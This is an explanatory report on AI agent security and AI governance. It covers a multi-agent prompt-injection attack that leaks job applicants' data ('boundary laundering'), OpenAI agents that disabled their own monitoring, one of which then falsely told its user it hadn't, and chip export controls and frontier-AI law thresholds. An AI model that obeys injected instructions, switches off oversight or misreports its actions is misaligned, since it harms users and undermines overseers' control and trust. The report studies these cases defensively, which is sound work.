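The protection can also fail when one CaMeL agent gives instructions to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents: a coordinator, one that searched a database, and one that sent notifications. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

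The first two agents followed their plans. The coordinator then put the summary, which included the hidden instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any system of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

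Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions. They tested it with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate instructions and data | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL on each agent stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks, even though the gap exists in principle. An attacker who knows about the gap could target it, so the 0.2% attack success rate may understate the risk. The agents ran without any policies on sending data, so these figures measure the protection that fixed plans provide, not the labels. Separating instructions from data also reduced how many tasks the agents completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

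Claude Code has the same problem because its main agent can assign work to other agents. An instruction from the main agent looks to the receiving agent like a request from the user, so anything in it seems authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the main agent hands over the work and again when the results come back.

### Agents that switched off their monitors

Tracking untrusted data doesn't help when an agent misreads a genuine instruction from its user. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such incidents at OpenAI. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched the company's Slack history. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed the monitoring from a program it was moving,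 to match the code it was using as a template. That agent then told its user that it hadn't removed the monitoring.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the other on GPT-6 Astra. Both had considered whether they should keep the monitoring. OpenAI suggested that they may have been too persistent in completing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

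The first agent stretched an instruction about one search to cover something different. Anthropic's classifier sometimes similarly misjudges what a user has agreed to, so a second model might have approved the change. A fixed rule that no agent may alter security alerts would be more reliable, because it wouldn't depend on how anyone reads the instruction. The company could enforce the rule by giving coding agents no access to the alert settings.

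The second incident is harder to prevent this way, because the monitor was part of the program that the agent was supposed to change. A classifier might not have checked the edit either. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets agents edit files inside a project without a check because users can review the changes later. OpenAI could instead check the program before it runs and refuse to launch it without a monitor. This would also deal with several other cases OpenAI had seen in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

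OpenAI had already met related problems. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused staff access to a model designed for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't detected. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. It later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported at GPT-6 Astra's launch that Astra had drawn about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement, but a company that runs agents on this scale will still see some of them overstep.

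### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Attackers can also take over the computer of someone who is allowed to use an agent. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's account of how they did it:

- **June:** An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the team.
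- **September:** The attackers offered another engineer a job interview at a company that didn't exist, and sent a coding test that contained malware.
- **20 October:** They used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from the wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the currency XRP, and then they moved on to others.

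Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, adds that the first engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. None of these reports explains how the attackers used Binance's internal tool. They may have tricked it or simply given it commands from the engineer's computer. In the second case, checking the user's identity would probably not have stopped them, because the commands would have come from a computer that Binance had issued to a real employee.

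Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, sees the victim's own AI tool as the only new element in the attack, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The rest of the attack used familiar methods, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and did not require an AI model. Better defences against prompt injection might therefore have made no difference. Narrower permissions for the engineers and their tools, or a second person's approval for large transfers, might have limited the loss however the attackers got in.

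### What an agent's identity is good for

Knowing which agent took an action is still useful, first for accountability. OpenAI's second agent gave its user a false account of what it had done. A log that records every change under the agent's own identifier would show the removal regardless of what the agent claimed, and investigators could use it to look for similar changes by the same agent. If the agent worked under its user's login, they would first have to separate its changes from the user's. Lee points out that a company can't escape liability by blaming its AI, so it also needs records to show what precautions it took.

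Identifying actors also lets a company withdraw their access. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance cancelled the credentials connected to the affected engineers after the theft. A company can do the same to a hijacked agent if the agent has its own credentials. If the agent shares credentials with other software, cancelling them may shut down everything else that uses them, so staff may hesitate to do it.

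Credentials need to be revoked quickly. The attackers reached the two developers' systems nine days before the theft, so Binance would have had time to cancel credentials if it had noticed. Once the transfers began, it had only minutes. Revocation also can't take back information the attackers already have, which is why resetting the first engineer's credentials in June didn't stop them from finding the next one. Credentials that expire automatically help when nobody notices the intrusion.

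Limits on delegation work even if no one notices that something has gone wrong. An agent that can read only one customer file can leak only that file, whether it obeyed a stranger, misread its user or took orders from a stolen laptop. These limits don't stop harm within the agent's permissions, such as paying the wrong supplier from an account it is supposed to use. To prevent that, the company has to check the payment itself.

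## Controlling chips and cloud computing

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, a handful of factories make them, and one can cost as much as a car. People can copy a password or a model's weights over the internet, but not a chip. This makes chips an obvious place for a government to restrict access to AI, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced ones from China.

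American officials and researchers have tried or proposed seven kinds of gate, which rely on different facts:

| Gate | Decides by | What the enforcer can observe | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of barred companies | actor | the buyer's name | a new company |
| Country rule | actor | the destination and the buyer's headquarters | resale through a third country |
| Know-your-customer check | actor | a cloud customer's papers, payments and owners | a front company |
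| Performance limit | product | the chip's specifications | a chip just under the limit |
| End-use rule | action | what the buyer declares and the seller knows | a false declaration |
| Workload classification | action | how a customer's job uses the chips | splitting or disguising the job |
| Location check | action | how fast a chip answers a signal | unplugging the chip or stealing its key |

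### Repairing a list of companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions. Exporters need a licence to sell them controlled goods. Checking a buyer's name against the list is easy, but a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name. Until 2025, the restrictions didn't automatically cover legally separate subsidiaries.

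BIS tried to fix this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. The rule adds stakes together, so it covers a company if two listed companies each own 25% of it. Exporters would have to trace shareholders through several layers of companies instead of looking up a name, and a listed owner could still avoid the rule by cutting its stake to 49%.

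The rule lasted about six weeks before the US suspended it for a year in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries. The rule still exists, but Washington has found it more useful as a concession in trade talks than as a way to close the gap.

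The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips, because exporters already need a licence to sell these to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. Exporters therefore need a licence to sell them to a new subsidiary of a Beijing company even if the subsidiary isn't listed. The suspension leaves a wider gap for less advanced goods, where the list may be the only restriction.

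A list also depends on officials agreeing to add names. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had spent months pushing for action on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and that Commerce had obstructed it, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

### Chips built to fit under a limit

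A performance limit requires no information about the buyer. The US measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

Anyone can check whether a chip's specifications exceed a limit, but manufacturers can also design chips to stay just within it. The first limit, in October 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. A year later the US dropped that criterion and set new limits, including one at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

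Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Chinese developers such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still ordered these weakened chips in large numbers. Nvidia broke no rule by selling them. The gate arguably worked, since the buyers got slower chips than they wanted, but it limited only calculating speed. The H20 has faster memory than the standard H100, which is an advantage for running a finished model, so the limit missed much of what made the chip useful.

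### How many chips smugglers have moved

Buyers who want the full-strength chips can smuggle them. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study from the policy institute IAPS, found that smuggling was happening only "to a limited extent" but might grow. Later estimates are much higher, though they measure different things.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases, so the estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling is discovered, which nobody knows. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the computing power that China acquired for training models that year.

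Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip) were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, which is close to the bottom of the range, so most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling investigators have missed.

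Two other methods point to a large trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap of $3.2 billion is hard to dismiss. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks chips from factory to destination. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) use its data in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* to conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, that would be around a million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis sells this data and doesn't publish all of its workings.

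Some of the trade in smuggled chips is quite open. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025) reports on a Financial Times investigation which found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. The investigation drew on sales contracts, company filings and interviews.

#### Shell companies and false labels

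Prosecutions show how chips are smuggled. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Buyers claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Their front company was presented as a real estate business but had never handled a property sale. According to the charges, it exported 400 older A100 chips, and the group received $3.9 million from China.

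At about $30,000 per chip, the Texas case involved some 5,000 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median. Some cases are larger, such as the $2.5 billion one mentioned in AppleInsider's *Nvidia's chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 1 December 2026, he told a congressional committee under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling, and he did not deny them. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) presents this as a confession that Nvidia did the smuggling, but the quoted transcript doesn't support that.

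### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also use restricted chips without moving them to China. It could, for example, legally rent thousands of H100s in Malaysia, even though it couldn't legally buy them. This was legal because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

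Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials also suspect it of smuggling some chips into China, which would have been illegal all along. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and the Justice Department later took the lead, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Neither department had announced any charges by 1 December 2026.

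Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and attributes more of it to renting than to smuggling. If both estimates are roughly right, the old rules failed to keep more than a million H100-equivalents of computing power from the companies they were meant to restrict.

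#### The remote-access rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap with a combined gate. An exporter, or anyone who later transfers the chips, needs a licence if four conditions hold:

- **Product:** The chips are advanced enough for the existing controls to cover them.
- **Action:** A data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power.
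- **Actor:** The customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
- **Knowledge:** The exporter knows this. Under US export law, that includes being aware of a high probability, so exporters can't protect themselves by not asking.

Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt, because BIS doesn't consider them a comparable security threat. A data centre that already had large Chinese customers has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them.

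The threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, these would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A Chinese laboratory therefore can't train a very large model below the threshold, but it can run smaller experiments or serve a finished model to users.

It could also rent 700 H100s at each of ten data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts centres together if they are networked to share work as a single unit. Training one large model usually requires such a network, but answering users' questions doesn't, because each centre can run its own copy of the model. The threshold is therefore much better at preventing large training runs than large-scale use.

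The control still applies to a chip after its sale. If a Thai data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it then needs a licence. The same rule covers chips built into a foreign-made server. A change of customer is hard to detect because the original exporter may have no further contact with the buyer.

### What a cloud provider can check

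Cloud companies are in a better position to know who their customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require these companies to keep records, verify customers who rent enough computing power to develop a frontier model, and report high-risk ones. Officials would adjust the threshold over time to keep covering frontier developers without inconveniencing everyone else. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar requirements for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Providers would verify these customers' identities and tell the government when one trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks.

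The November rule puts part of this idea into force. Exporters, chip factories and data centres must now investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A front company can still hide its owner, as it can from an AI company. But a provider can afford to check these customers more thoroughly than an AI company can check chatbot users. Renting 760 H100s at $2 per chip per hour costs over $13 million a year, so the provider can afford several days of investigation per customer. Few honest customers of that size would find it a burden to show who owns them.

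#### Recognising a training run

The customer's identity doesn't show what the chips are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could often work this out from information they already collect for billing, without reading the customer's data or code. A large training job typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with steady heavy traffic between them, whereas a model that answers users can run on small groups of chips, and its activity rises and falls with the time of day.

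A provider could begin with a simple rule, such as flagging any customer that uses more than a certain number of chips for more than a week. It could then ask the customer what the job is and compare the answer with the customer's pattern of chip use. Classifiers trained on this kind of usage data have reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that this result may not carry over to frontier models in a commercial data centre.

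Frontier training runs are so rare that most jobs flagged as frontier training would be false alarms. Looking only at the largest customers avoids most of these false alarms, because there may be just a few dozen such customers and a person can follow up with each one.

Customers also had no reason to fool those classifiers. A customer who wants to hide a training run could divide it between providers, which would slow it considerably, or run other work alongside it to blur the pattern. Neither method reduces the number of chips the customer must rent, so size is probably the most reliable signal a provider has.

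### Checking where a chip is

Smuggled chips are outside any cooperative provider's data centre, so finding them requires a different kind of check. One proposal is to make the chip prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

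maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip replies to a server in 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 kilometres of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so they can't make a distant chip appear close.

However, a chip that has not been smuggled can appear farther away than it is, because signals travel more slowly than light and rarely take a straight route. The scheme's operator would need servers near every large data centre and would have to investigate slow replies before punishing anyone. A smuggler could also extract the key and put it in a computer in Singapore, though good hardware makes that difficult. If the smuggler disconnected the chip instead, it would miss its check, and officials would learn that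 it had disappeared but not where it had gone.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. The checks would address diversion but not rental, because a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Beijing company were using it over the internet.

### The rules in early December 2026

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licence to sell advanced chips to companies based in China or other D:5 countries | in force |
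| Licence to provide such companies with large amounts of computing power | in force since 19 November |
| Licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | in force since 19 November |
| Affiliates Rule | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | formally withdrawn on 19 November |
| Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which would put controls on remote use into law | passed by the House of Representatives |

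In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expected RASA and further legislation to follow. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January and could still change it.

### The cost to honest buyers

The most ambitious of these controls never took effect. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained barred from buying them. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Brazil, faced a national cap, by default about 50,000 H100s' worth of chips through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year didn't count towards the cap.

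A cap on a whole country can block a buyer for reasons unrelated to that buyer. A Polish cloud company might have passed every check and still gone without chips because other Polish companies had used up the country's allowance. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Supporters could reply that smugglers can't avoid a worldwide rule by moving to another country. The November rule covers five countries where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but a smuggler who can no longer use Malaysia can try somewhere else. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties, but it uses both measures only after a new route has appeared. The narrower rule spares honest buyers in well over a hundred countries, but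 its enforcement will usually lag behind smuggling.

Within the five countries, companies headquartered in the US don't need the licence if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor serving the same local hospitals has to apply and wait. BIS has some reason to trust companies it can easily prosecute, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over local rivals.

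The effects were quick. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of reporting by the firm of that name, says that Nvidia told partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that was rental to Chinese companies, which the rule is meant to stop, so only part of the sum measures harm to legitimate buyers. But a blanket halt in shipments affects every customer in those countries, including those with no Chinese business.

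### Recalling a chip

Getting past a hardware gate costs far more than getting past a software one. The phone checks for 24,000 false accounts would cost less than a single H100. At $30,000 each, 660,000 H100s would cost about $20 billion, and the people storing and shipping them would risk prison. Investigators also have physical evidence. Chipmakers know how many chips they made, customs offices record shipments, and a data centre full of chips uses enough electricity for a town.

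The advantage disappears once a chip has arrived. An AI company can close a fraudulent account in seconds, but a chip smuggled into China in 2024 may work for years, and each new shipment adds to the stock. A chip seller has one chance to decide whether to trust a customer, while a cloud provider can reconsider every hour and cut the customer off. This is a good reason to rent computing power to questionable customers rather than sell them chips.

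This is also the strongest objection to the remote-access rule. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia depends on a data centre that the US can pressure. If it loses that access, it may turn to smuggled or Chinese-made chips that the US cannot switch off, or make up for missing chips by distilling American models. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and run the finished models abroad. BIS can answer that neither smugglers nor Chinese factories can quickly replace so much rented capacity. That is probably true for now, but it will become less true as Chinese production grows.

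## Deciding which developers a law covers

Chip controls affect who can train a large model. A safety law must specify who has to follow its rules while training one, for example by publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. Lawyers call the test for who is covered a trigger. Entity-based regulation covers companies with some characteristic, such as a large research budget, so it gates by actor. Model-based regulation covers models with some property, usually the amount of computation used to train them. Use-based regulation covers particular uses, such as choosing whom to hire. Model-based and use-based rules both gate by action, because they depend on what someone builds or does with AI.

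Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws on the most advanced AI to be mainly entity-based. Their reasons are mostly complaints about the alternatives.

### What goes wrong with uses and models

One example of a use-based law is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever a system could materially affect someone's access to a job or service. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advert. Use-based rules also come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can't detect that and may be deceived themselves.

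SB 1047, a California bill, is an example of model-based regulation. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so ordinary models would eventually exceed that threshold, and legislators added a second condition of $100 million in training costs. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released early versions of its o1 models, which work through a problem before answering. Their performance depends partly on how much computation they use for each answer, which a training-compute threshold doesn't measure. The small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

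Training compute is also hard to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the computation one model uses to write practice problems for another, runs that fail and restart, and training that continues after release. They would also have to decide how to treat a successor that falls below the threshold because a covered model discovered a more efficient design. Two states might decide these questions differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training runs to catch this, with no direct gain in safety.

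A law could instead cover developers whose models have dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not looking for those abilities, at a time when the public relies on developers to find out what their models can do.

Rules about individual models would miss risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor for misuse. A company might also own a capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together.

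### A line at $1 billion

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a different trigger, based on spending. A "covered frontier developer" is any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work on broadly trained models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of achieving reasoning comparable to or better than a typical human's. They present the figure as an illustration and suggest that a legislature could instead count only spending on computing.

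One argument for entity-based laws, which regulate developers rather than individual models, is that AI companies resemble banks. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it is made, so regulators can approve drugs one by one, but a financial product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank behind it fails, so regulators supervise the bank. AI models are more like the financial product, since developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them. Under an entity-based law, a developer could report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and nobody would need to decide whether an update counted as a new model.

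Spending can also be hard to define, since a company might buy chips that last five years or get free computing from an investor. But accountants routinely deal with such questions, unlike questions about synthetic training data. The "aim" in the sample wording seems to be a bigger problem, because a company could describe the same research as work on a better office assistant.

A developer could also split itself into several companies that each spend $900 million. Courts and regulators can already deal with this, for example by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so a sudden reorganisation at one of them would be easy to notice. This reasoning is convincing for a subsidiary, but less so for a start-up that a large company funds and supplies with chips but doesn't control.

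### The triggers now in force

In 2025, California passed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026 and combines a model test with a company test. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

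According to the National Law Review, all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents within 15 days. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state their assessments of risks from using their own models. The full duties therefore fall on a handful of companies, such as OpenAI and Google.

The law became narrower as it moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

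A revenue test can miss a well-funded developer that has little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product to sell. Such a company could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and still escape the heavier duties. A test based on research spending would cover it once it spent the money.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have covered some models below the compute threshold. Amendments agreed with the governor changed the company test to match California's, which is $500 million in revenue, and the law applies from January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier*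 (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules on general-purpose models based on the model rather than the company that developed it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it.

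The lower European threshold covers many more models. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above it by June 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold but below the American ones. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that surprised many American developers at the end of 2024, used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations and falls below both.

### Kaplan's figures

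Anthropic's chief science officer has provided new evidence on how well these thresholds work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. Outside estimates had typically been too high.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Anthropic therefore didn't get under the line by leaving out reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that Mythos and Fable used more.

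If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer in California, because one model above the threshold is enough. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a frontier model, and its safety frameworks and risk assessments concern frontier models too. If California counts operations as Anthropic does, those duties did not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less willing company could skip them.

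This is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan predicted. They discussed a mixed design in which developing one large model makes a company subject to the law, which then covers all its risky activities. California adopted that trigger but not the broader coverage. Extending the duties to every model a covered company develops would fix much of the problem without changing the trigger.

Training compute still has some use as a measure despite the disclosure. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But much of it goes into experiments that never become a product, so a company's total use may be a better measure of what it can do than the size of any one training run. That favours deciding which companies to cover by their computing use, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow.

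Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, so a limit based on it wouldn't become outdated in the way a compute threshold does. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the technique behind o1. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. These objections are much the same as those made against compute thresholds.

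### Developers below every line

Four imaginary developers show how differently the triggers work:

| Developer | California's full duties | EU presumption | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory: every model at 5 × 10^25, $10 billion revenue, $5 billion research | no | yes | yes |
| Laboratory with no product: one model at 2 × 10^26, no revenue, $1.5 billion research | no, basic duties only | yes | yes |
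| Start-up: one model at 2 × 10^25, $60 million research | no | yes | no |
| Late follower: one model at 3 × 10^24, $10 million research | no | no | no |

The late follower is the main difficulty for Ball and Ramakrishnan. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

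At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Reaching the same ability would cost $23 million after one year and $4 million after two, even if chips didn't get cheaper. These estimates leave out salaries and failed experiments, and a small firm may not know the best methods. Still, a developer could spend many times the $4 million and remain far below $1 billion.

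Kaplan's figures weaken the case for a 10^26 threshold, but they also suggest that a frontier model can cost less to train than many people assumed. If so, other developers may catch up sooner. Nesov is less worried, arguing that the most dangerous abilities may take more computing. For instance, if Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. Both the operation count for Fable 5 and the efficiency gain are guesses.

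Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer to dangerous models well behind the frontier. A second entity-based law might work if only a few firms were making them, but they doubt the number would stay small. Strict rules on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without international cooperation. They recommend spending heavily on defences, such as making infrastructure harder to attack, and argue that the leading companies would need special supervision in any case.

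A compute threshold wouldn't solve this either. It would have to rise as training runs grow to keep covering only the most advanced models, but fall sixfold a year to keep covering a fixed danger. After three years of falling, a threshold that started at 10^26 operations would be at about 5 × 10^23, close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and would cover many harmless models. Because one threshold can't serve both purposes, a law with a high threshold should be judged on how well it supervises the leading developers. Developers behind them need other controls, such as checks on DNA orders.

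### The proposals of 2026

The federal government has been restricting models without written criteria for when restrictions apply. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the Washington advocacy group ARI, describes the restrictions on Mythos and the request to delay GPT-5.6 in June as a de facto licensing scheme. Developers can't tell in advance whether such a scheme will cover them.

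In August, ARI proposed a replacement in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The law would cover a developer that had trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending condition protects small firms as computing gets cheaper. But because a developer must meet both conditions, the law would not cover the leading laboratory in the table, despite its $5 billion budget. Requiring only one of the conditions would cover that laboratory, but might also cover some large companies whose models are far from the frontier.

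ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy. It wants the regulator to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. That definition would again give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, unless government examiners did the testing, as ARI also proposes.

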